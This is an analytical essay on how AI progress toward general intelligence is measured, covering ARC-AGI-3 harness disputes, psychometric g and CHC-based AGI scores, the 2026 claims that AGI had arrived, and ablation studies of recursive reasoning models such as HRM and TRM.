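The low scores of early 2026 had prompted different explanations. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and attributed their scores of under 1% to three recurring reasoning errors. OpenAI's researchers read this analysis and looked at the attempts of their newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They were surprised that a model that had solved old problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game scored only 7.8% on simple puzzles.

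In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders blame the official harness. They explain that it deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One picture of a game has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about 42 pictures. People need around 50 actions for some levels, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the model reached the end.

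OpenAI's products keep the model's reasoning and summarise a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. When the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol with these two settings, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

News coverage compared OpenAI's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% and reported that OpenAI claimed the lead. The comparison is unreliable because OpenAI used the easier public games, while Opus 5's 30.2% appears to be a verified score on the hidden games.

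ARC Prize used a plain setup with the same instructions for every model so that differences in score would come from the models. It also thought that a truly general system should not need software that people have adapted to each new task. In the official instructions, ARC Prize told each model that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn, so the model could have written down anything it would need later. A model that fails to do this lacks a useful skill, though OpenAI could reply that it had trained its models to rely on a different kind of memory.

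The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* adds the complaint that ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had, which would make the comparison unequal.

Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's argument. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allowed general settings that a company offers to all its customers. These settings differ between companies, which creates "a potential parity issue", but he considered that acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and costs. The two scores for GPT-6 Astra follow this policy.

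Astra's results support OpenAI's account of the problem. In the standard harness, raising reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased Astra's score from 38.6% to 62.7%. It also cut the cost from about $48,000 to $26,000, because Astra needed fewer moves. With the provider adapter, the score was at least 98.4% at every setting from medium to maximum. Extra reasoning apparently made up for some of the memory lost in the standard harness, though the adapter scores were too close to 100% to show much difference between settings.

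The score with preserved reasoning is the better estimate of how well these systems learn, because a person taking a test would remember their thoughts from earlier moves. The models themselves must also have improved a great deal, since OpenAI's score rose from 7.78% to 62.7% between July and September even without preserved reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness and slightly behind it with preserved reasoning, so a claim that either one learns more efficiently has to specify the harness.

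### Practising for the test

In 2019 Chollet wrote that a good benchmark should avoid tasks for which developers can generate new data at will. He thought handmade puzzles met this condition, but language models can now invent puzzles too. A company can ask a model for new puzzles in the same style, have it solve them, check the answers automatically, train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat. Millions of these puzzles would cover most of the ideas likely to be in the hidden set. The model would then gain skill from generated data, which is what Chollet wanted benchmarks to prevent.

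ARC Prize believes that this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not companies intended it. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses these colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention the benchmark. This shows that the model was trained on ARC-AGI material, but not how much that material contributed to its score, since knowing the colours does not help in finding a rule.

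The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 are a stronger defence because they use mechanics that the public games lack. However, a system could still have practised on a wide enough range of imitation games, and a high score would not show whether it had. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize argued that reasoning models can automate a field only if they know enough about it and the field provides an exact way to check their answers. Six months later, Astra succeeded in games with no instructions and little feedback, which counts against this claim unless its training included many similar games.

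The older ARC puzzles are still hard for systems trained on limited data. mvakde, whose small transformer scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 without outside data, got only 7% on ARC-AGI-2 and considers the benchmark still unsolved as a test of data efficiency. A larger network of 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard in the 2026 competition. People can inspect what these networks were trained on, as they can with CompressARC and AlexNot, so their scores are better evidence of learning from few examples than commercial models' scores are.

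Chollet's original rules may exclude commercial models, because he wrote that nobody should use the test to benchmark systems with more extensive prior knowledge than it assumes. His formula is less restrictive, because P counts only knowledge that helps with the task, and most of what a language model knows about law or cooking doesn't help it slide coloured blocks. Nobody knows how much of a model's knowledge does help, so it is uncertain whether Astra learned these games more efficiently than people did or simply started with more relevant knowledge.

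### What a full score leaves open

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A perfect score on 55 games is evidence that a system can do this for one kind of skill. The foundation says its benchmarks measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and it expects to need a new benchmark whenever models close the gap the last one exposed. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before o3, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months.

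Nobody has established how well a score predicts performance on other tasks. Chollet admitted this in 2019, but suggested that a machine that solved his puzzles at a human level could handle a wide range of other human tasks. He called this claim highly speculative and warned that unforeseen shortcuts might undermine it. Later results have partly supported him. ARC Prize's organisers point out that the mathematical proofs of 2026 required models to set goals, plan, remember and explore, as ARC-AGI-3 does. But the same generation of models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, so success at the games does not extend to every kind of office work.

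The score also measures efficiency only in moves and leaves out cost. Astra's 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or about $20 per game at most. Astra learned with fewer moves than most people but was about 17 times as expensive. Computing costs are falling quickly, so this may not be true for long.

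ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will address what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. In ARC-AGI-3 a model may have to discover an unfamiliar rule, but the designers wrote that rule and know what counts as winning. A test of invention will need a way to judge ideas that its designers did not think of.

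ARC-AGI-4 will also be harder to calibrate against people. Every earlier version used tasks that untrained people could solve, often within minutes. Many people rarely produce an idea that is new to the world, and those who do may take years. If few human testers can pass, a model's failure will not show that it lacks an ability ordinary people have.

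## Measuring breadth against human abilities

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns one kind of game, but people can also follow a film, remember a conversation and write a letter. To measure breadth, researchers have to decide which abilities to count. Several have borrowed the list that psychologists compiled by testing people.

### How psychologists infer g

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Psychologists measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. These invented figures show the typical pattern.

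| | Vocabulary | Pattern puzzles | Arithmetic | Digit recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Pattern puzzles | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit recall | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Spearman proposed that a single hidden factor, g, contributes to performance on every test. A test's loading is its correlation with g, and in his model the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. If the four tests here have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the correlation between vocabulary and puzzles is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Four loadings therefore account for all six correlations, though real data never fit this neatly.

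A common measure of the factor's strength is the share of all variation in scores that a single weighted total can capture. In this example it is about 57%. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) gives 40–60% as typical for people and notes that g also predicts education and job performance.

g may not cause anything. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations between test scores can arise without a general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 independent small skills and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will then share about 25 skills, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5.

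Later psychologists found that some tests correlate with each other more strongly than g alone would predict. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, named after three of them, explains this with a hierarchy of abilities. The hierarchy has g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning, acquired knowledge, memory and processing speed in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction or scanning a picture for a shape, at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow this scheme.

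### Why machines need not have a g

Factor analysis describes how the members of a population differ. If everyone had identical abilities, the analysis would find no g, though people would be no less intelligent. A factor found across people may therefore be missing in another population. For example, if four specialised programs each score 100 on a different test and 0 on the other three, the correlation between any two of the tests is −1/3.

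People also have the same kind of brain, which may be why a quick test of digit recall can partly indicate how well they reason. A computer can recall a million digits without being able to reason, so the same test would be of little use for measuring the computer's reasoning.

Researchers could also mistake strong correlations between benchmarks for evidence of broad ability. Language models do show such correlations, but these could arise because companies build each model to improve on the last and train most of them on similar text. Correlations also don't measure the level of performance, so a group of very weak models could have a strong common factor if some were slightly better than others at everything.

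Human tests can still be useful for machines, but a list of human abilities reflects a choice about what to measure. Its success with people is no evidence that machines' abilities divide up in the same way.

### A score out of ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The team of more than 30 included Kevin McGrew, a leading CHC theorist, and Gary Marcus. They adapted ten abilities from CHC theory and gave each one 10% of the total score, so that 100% means AGI. They left out physical skills.

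| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
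| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out a passage in 60 seconds | 3% | 3% |
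| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each ability has several parts. Retrieval, for example, gives 6 points for fluency (producing ideas quickly) and 4 for accuracy (not inventing facts). One question is about the key strategy of Napoleon's South African campaign, and the right answer is that there was no such campaign. Both models got 4 of the 6 points for fluency and none of the 4 for accuracy.

The definition lists tasks for people to judge using the best tests they have, rather than a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but two graders may give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are also a matter of judgement. If long-term storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall to 44%.

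GPT-5 scores zero for storing new memories, which is its most striking result. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this inability perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI and call the usual workarounds "capability contortions". One workaround is to keep everything in a very long input, which is expensive and fails for work that takes weeks. They think a real solution might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

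However, most of their examples test only whether the system remembers something, such as a grocery list or the plot of a film. A model that keeps good notes could pass these tests without any change to its weights, so a grader has to decide whether the notes count as part of the system, much as ARC Prize had to decide which harnesses to allow.

These scores are out of date, but Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Astra's success at unfamiliar games suggests that it would score much higher than GPT-5 on reasoning, where GPT-5 scored zero for working out rules from feedback. But the games don't test speech, music or memory of conversations from the previous week, so they can't give Astra a total score.

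### Penalising uneven profiles

Adding up ten scores lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no long-term memory is not general, however good its mathematics. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages,

Mₚ = (Σ sᵢ^p / n)^(1/p),

where sᵢ is the score on ability i, n is the number of abilities, and p determines how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which weak scores pull down sharply, and at p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean. For scores of 100 and 25, the three averages are 62.5, 40 and 50. Fourati's final score is the mean of Mₚ over every p from −1 to 1.

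He used an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5 and obtained these results.

| Value of p | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%. Fourati supports the lower figures by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. But the two scales share only a range of 0 to 100. Later systems have scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and those scores don't imply that their abilities are almost perfectly balanced.

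The formula is also extremely sensitive to zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with one-millionth of full marks. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from zero to 1% of full marks, its ordinary average would rise by 0.1 points, but its final score would jump from 24% to about 36%. If it scored 30% of full marks for storage, which a simple notebook might be enough to achieve, its final score would be about 55%.

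Fourati is right that an average can hide a disabling weakness. But his single number mostly reflects how bad the worst ability is, and graders can't reliably distinguish 0% from 1%. The full list of ten scores, which Hendrycks and colleagues already recommend publishing, shows the same weakness without this problem.

### A common factor across language models

Krakauer looked for a general factor in the models' results instead of starting with a list of human abilities. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to models from December 2025. More than half of the scores were missing, because older models were never tested on newer benchmarks and companies stop reporting results on older benchmarks. Only 19 models had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level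 science.

For those 19 models, a single factor captured 90% of the variation, far more than it does in people. This is partly because newer models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the overall upward trend, the figure fell to 77%. In an earlier analysis of 591 models and 12 benchmarks, Ilić and Gignac found 66%. They preferred to call the factor "achievement" rather than intelligence, because it seemed to reflect acquired knowledge more than reasoning about new problems.

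Krakauer then divided the models by release date. Comparing models from the same period reduces the effect of time. These figures come from four benchmarks, without the science test.

| Period | Models | Variation captured by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 – 2025 | 4 | 64% |

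Krakauer thinks the factor peaked because every laboratory was training larger models on more text, and weakened when laboratories began to specialise in step-by-step reasoning, coding and tool use. He concludes that AI is developing towards more varied abilities rather than towards AGI, and that researchers should count the dimensions of intelligence instead of looking for one general quantity. He also thinks that testing models without their tools is like testing a literate person without letting them write anything down.

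This may be right, but there is little evidence for it. Three or four models are too few to establish anything, as Krakauer accepts for the last period. The fall from 92% to 80% comes from comparing eight models with seven, and rising scores could also explain it. Average scores rose considerably between those two periods, and as scores approach 100%, the remaining differences between models are small and partly random, so correlations weaken even if the models have not specialised.

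A more basic problem with Krakauer's evidence for trade-offs is that his method would produce negative correlations even if no trade-off existed. After he subtracted the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between the five main benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this to mean that improving one ability weakens another. But the five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so subtracting it leaves roughly how far each score lies above or below the model's own average. Those differences must add up to about zero, so with five benchmarks their average correlation will be close to −0.25.

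Among the ten correlations, competition mathematics is still positively correlated with graduate science after the subtraction, as is school arithmetic with coding. This is some evidence for separate groups of abilities, like the broad abilities in CHC theory, though it comes from only 19 models.

### Levels and faculties

Google DeepMind researchers have proposed two schemes that compare machines with people. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues rate how well a system performs separately from the range of tasks it covers. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

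Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaFold is superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues classed the 2023 version of ChatGPT as emerging AGI because it was competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays, but not at most. The scheme separates breadth from level, which much of the public argument fails to do. However, Morris and colleagues didn't specify the set of tasks, so two people could apply the scheme carefully and still put the same model on different levels.

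The company's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) addresses this gap by listing ten cognitive faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own thinking, for example by knowing when an answer is probably wrong. Executive functions include planning and resisting a habitual response. For each faculty, testers would give the same unpublished tasks to a system and a representative sample of adults, then report where the system falls in the human range.

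A system's rating depends heavily on the comparison group. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as a fixed standard, while the DeepMind framework compares a system with adults across the full range of ability. A model could score above the median adult in metacognition and still be worse at it than most people whose jobs depend on good judgement. The DeepMind framework also treats learning and social cognition as separate faculties, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills over several abilities. The framework is a plan for building tests, and several faculties had few good tests when DeepMind published it.

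### Predicting success from what a task demands

Even with a better list of abilities, an average score doesn't show whether a system fails on easy tasks or hard ones. Suppose two systems each solve half of a set of tasks. One solves all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, while the other solves half of each. The first is predictable, so its users can learn what to trust it with. In 2021 José Hernández-Orallo, who co-designed the anytime intelligence test, and his colleagues proposed plotting a system's success rate against the difficulty of the tasks. On this plot, the first system's curve drops sharply where the hard tasks begin, while the second's stays flat at one half.

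Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, use such curves to argue that evaluators can measure generality without assuming that an inner quality called intelligence exists. They define generality as 1/S, where S is the spread of a system's successes across difficulty levels. This works for systems with the same total success, like the two above, but otherwise it can give a more capable system a lower score. For example, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 4 can do everything that a system that stops at difficulty 2 can do, and more, but it gets only about a third of the generality score because its successes are more widely spread.

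Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) developed the idea into a practical method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales for what a task demands, covering abilities such as reasoning and metacognition, several kinds of knowledge, and features such as how unusual the task is. A language model rates each question on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. The researchers applied the scales to about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and tested 15 language models on those questions.

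A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has an ability of 4.5 for reasoning and 3 for knowledge of law. If a question about an obscure tax rule demands 2 for reasoning and 4 for law, the model will probably get it wrong because it doesn't know enough law. The researchers trained a separate program to predict the chance of success from all 18 demands.

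These predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure needs a baseline, because always predicting success would be 80% accurate for a model that gets 80% of questions right. Better evidence is that the method beat predictors trained on the text of the questions, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were new to it. This advantage should have disappeared if the scales captured only the quirks of particular benchmarks.

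The scales also avoid a problem with factor analysis. Krakauer's factor changes when someone adds a new model to the data, whereas a task's demand for reasoning stays the same whichever models attempt it. But people chose the 18 scales according to which demands they thought mattered, and the benchmarks consist mostly of questions with short, checkable answers. Predicting whether a model can manage a project for a month would be a much harder test.

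### The claims of September 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, used no scale of this kind when he launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", although OpenAI did not officially declare that it had built AGI. In an interview, Brockman said that people might look back on this period as when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

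A few days later, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Huang had a commercial interest in the claim because OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors. It was his second such declaration that year. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Hendrycks and colleagues had pointed out that popularity and revenue are poor evidence of AGI, because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

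The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. The society therefore compared Astra's results with the tests researchers had proposed over the years. The table shows the evidence on some of these tests as of that month.

| Test | What the machine has to do | Evidence for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Pass for a person in conversation | From earlier GPT models |
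| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers cannot account for | From earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Carry out tasks on a computer | 72.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions, with tools | 57.2% |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | None without a robot |

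The imitation game is the test that machines have most clearly passed. In a 2025 experiment by Jones and Bergen, judges talked to a person and a machine for five minutes and took GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time. This shows how well a model can imitate people in a short chat, but most researchers no longer equate that with general intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence, but ARC Prize itself said it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

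Most of the other tests have no pass mark, so 72.6% on computer tasks is neither a success nor a failure. The society also notes that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions of intelligence. The coffee test and Goertzel's robot student test, in which a robot has to enrol at a university and earn a degree, both need a body. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* says people often attribute the coffee test to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. A fair trial of either test would require Astra to control a robot, and it might then fail because of the robot's hands.

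The society adds that people should not credit one system with another's work. An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra found the company's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Astra helped formalise and check it.

The consultancy Forrester concluded in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that Astra met the definition of AGI the firm had published 13 months earlier. Setting a standard in advance is better than declaring success without one, but Forrester's verdict assumes that the model is in the right harness. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, said in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test for AGI.

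Marcus objected to Huang's claim by citing a test he had devised in 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten varied tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include understanding a new film, mastering almost any new video game within hours, turning arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and writing a book that deserves a Pulitzer Prize. In remarks quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus said that as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them.

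That already looks too strict for the games and the proofs, where Astra had at least come close. Marcus could reply that a set of puzzle games is not "almost any" game, and that one formalised proof is not an arbitrary one. But the list measures level of ability as much as breadth. Its ten items include writing a prize-winning book or screenplay and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Hardly anyone has done either, so almost every human would fail this test of general intelligence.

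## Testing a principle rather than a machine

A high score shows what a machine can do, but the principle its makers credit may have contributed little to it. The makers also chose the training data, the size of the network, the number of attempts at each problem and dozens of other settings, any of which could be the cause. To test the principle, researchers can remove the part of the machine that implements it, apply one unchanged method to many domains, compare two principles under equal conditions, or look for learners that reached the same solution independently.

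### Removing the part that gets the credit

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a research company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with only 27 million parameters. HRM has a slow module for planning and a fast module for details, and the fast module updates twice for each update of the slow one. Sapient based this design on the brain, which processes information at several speeds. The company reported that HRM scored 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

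In August, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported that HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on those from ARC-AGI-2. It also described an experiment in which researchers replaced both of HRM's modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM without any tuning. HRM used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.

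An outer loop mattered much more. The system feeds its draft answer back into the network and revises it, up to 16 times. A single revision raised the score by 13 points, and using eight passes instead of one doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training. When limited to one pass in the test, a network trained with 16 passes still scored more than 15 points higher than a network trained with one.

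HRM also trains on the example pairs of the puzzles it will be tested on, though not on the test answers. In the test it sees a new grid and the puzzle's ID number, without the examples, so it must already have learned the rule for that ID. When ARC Prize removed the other 560 puzzles from the training data, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. HRM therefore works much like CompressARC, by fitting a network to the target puzzles, and it can't attempt a puzzle whose ID it has never seen.

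*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) went further by replacing HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). The network alternately updates a set of working notes and an answer.

| | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 27 million | 5–7 million |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40% | 45% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5% | 8% |
| Hard Sudoku puzzles | 55% | 87% |
| Hard mazes | 75% | 85% |

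Going back to two separate networks lowered TRM's Sudoku score from 87.4% to 82.4%. To correct an error, a training algorithm works backwards through the network's calculation, and HRM saves memory by going back through only the last two of six steps. Using this shortcut in TRM had a much larger effect, lowering its score to 56.5%, almost the same as HRM's.

The result of a removal test depends on what replaces the missing part. When Jolicoeur-Martineau merged TRM's notes and answer into one state, its Sudoku score dropped to 71.9%, which suggested that the network needed both. But in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) reached 91.2% with a single state, compared with 77.3% for TRM at the end of training and 88.3% at its best. They made some parts of the state change quickly and others slowly, and took the answer only from the slow parts. Accuracy was 81.9% when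 the whole state changed at one speed, and 55% with no averaging over time. The network benefited from memory that changes at different speeds, which was part of Sapient's original idea, but it didn't need two modules or two states.

Removing parts of a system is most useful when it separates ideas that the designers presented together. *Harmonic* (2026) describes a language model with three levels that run at different speeds and send one another their prediction errors. Running all the levels at the same speed raised the loss from 8.18 to 8.68 bits per token. Replacing the error signals with ordinary ones changed the loss by at most 0.02, so the error signals contributed nothing measurable.

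An important component may not do what its name suggests. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) interfered with each of HRM's two states while the model was running. In Sudoku, the slow state held the developing solution, as a planner's state might, but in mazes the fast state held the partly finished route.

Removing part of a machine can break it without showing how it works. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports that TRM's score fell from 40% to zero when it was given the wrong puzzle IDs. This was almost certain to happen, because the ID is the network's only clue to the rule. Two other tests in the paper were more informative. Without a majority vote over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, TRM scored 29.25%. With the vote, it scored 38.25% after its first round of recursion and only 40.5% after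 its last.

Data errors can also change results by as much as the effect under study. Glass and colleagues found that TRM's code had rotated and reflected the training mazes in a way that made their solutions inconsistent with the test. After they corrected this, TRM scored 94.5% instead of the published 85.3%, a gain about as large as its published lead over HRM.

### One method in many domains

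A removal test usually covers one kind of task, so it gives little evidence about generality. In 2015 DeepMind tested generality more directly with an agent that learned 49 Atari games from the pixels and the score. The algorithm, network design and settings were the same for every game, and across the set the agent played about as well as a professional games tester. It learned each game from scratch, as DreamerV3 later did with its 150 tasks. The 2015 agent scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player needs a long series of correct moves to earn any points.

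DeepMind's AlphaZero followed in 2017. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and beat a leading program in each. DeepMind used the same network design and nearly all the same settings for the three games, but adjusted the amount of random exploration to the number of legal moves.

Calling a method "unchanged" across tasks leaves out any changes its designers made before the final test. DeepMind chose its Atari agent's settings by trying them out on five of the 49 games. Suppose a team tries 20 settings that are all equally good, and luck moves each one's average score by about 3 points. The best of the 20 will look about 5.6 points better than it is. A team that reports only the best setting may not notice that it has tuned its method to the test.

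A method can also be tested on many tasks that are very similar. The Atari games all ran on one console and were designed for people using a joystick. Chess, shogi and Go have two players, no chance and no hidden information, and AlphaZero was given the rules, so it could simulate the result of any move perfectly. No such simulator exists for negotiation or plumbing. DeepMind's MuZero later learned its own model instead of being given the rules, and the same algorithm could then play Atari games as well as the three board games. This was better evidence of generality than a fourth board game would have been, because it removed an assumption that the earlier tasks had shared.

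Statisticians have a formula for this kind of overlap. If results on any two of n tasks have a correlation of r, the average over all of them is only as informative as the average over

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

unrelated tasks. With 49 games and a correlation of 0.5, that is 49/25, or about two. A hundred more games from the same console would barely change the figure, while a few tasks of an entirely different kind could change it a lot.

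### A contest on equal terms

Success in many domains doesn't show that a rival principle would have done worse. Bennett tested two rival principles on tiny problems by comparing the weakest rules with the shortest. Sapient ran a larger test of rival principles when it adapted HRM to language. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same amount of training computation at each step in this table.

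| Model and training | General knowledge (MMLU) | School arithmetic (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, learns to predict questions and answers | 40.6% | 48.4% |
| Transformer, learns to predict only the answers | 47.7% | 69.8% |
| The same, but reads the whole question at once | 53.2% | 75.1% |
| HRM, with both training changes | 60.7% | 84.5% |

On general knowledge, the two training changes added 12.6 points and the architecture added 7.6. These shares depend on the order in which the changes were made, because HRM led by only 3.1 points under the original training. HRM also beat deeper and wider transformers that had three times as many parameters and used about the same computation.

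HRM's lead over TRM at equal computation depends on how the two are matched. TRM uses its whole network at every step, so it needs more computation per parameter than HRM. Wang and colleagues matched the totals either by giving TRM fewer steps or by making it smaller. On arithmetic, the version with fewer steps scored 67.6%, 17 points behind HRM, and the smaller version scored 78.5%, 6 points behind. HRM's developers ran this comparison, and they had more reason to tune HRM well than to tune its rivals.

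Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), who were outsiders, got a less favourable result in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*. They trained language models with 730 million parameters in which one block of layers runs eight times. They then tested the effect of adding a second state and a fast and slow schedule, keeping the parameters, computation and training text the same. Scores rose by more than a point on three of ten benchmarks and fell by more than a point on three others, including from 29.2% to 22% on a mathematics test. However, both states shared one module, whereas HRM-Text has two, and the team trained each version only once. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, but together they make a general advantage for the hierarchy look doubtful.

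A contest also needs tasks that at least one side can do. In *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) added an intermediate state to HRM, TRM and a related model, and found no consistent benefit. But they trained on a single graphics card, and every version solved almost no puzzles. They reasonably left the question open and proposed a study with repeated runs and criteria fixed in advance.

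A fuller protocol could compare planning with a learned world model against learning the value of each action directly, with both methods tested on the same terms.

| Condition | Terms |
|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | The same network design for reading observations, random starting weights, no outside data |
| Size | At most 20 million parameters |
| Tuning | 1,000 hours on one graphics card, using ten practice domains |
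| Test domains | 40, each by a different outside designer, secret until both teams have submitted their final code |
| Experience | 100,000 actions per domain |
| Computation | Six hours per run, including any planning |
| Repeats | Five runs per domain |

That makes 400 runs and 2,400 hours of computing, which a university group could afford. After training, the designers would change the goal in each domain and allow 1,000 more actions. A simulated delivery robot that had learned to be fast might now have to save energy. A world model should help because its predictions about the motors and roads would still hold, even though the values learned for fast deliveries would no longer fit the goal. The side with the higher average score over the five runs would win the domain.

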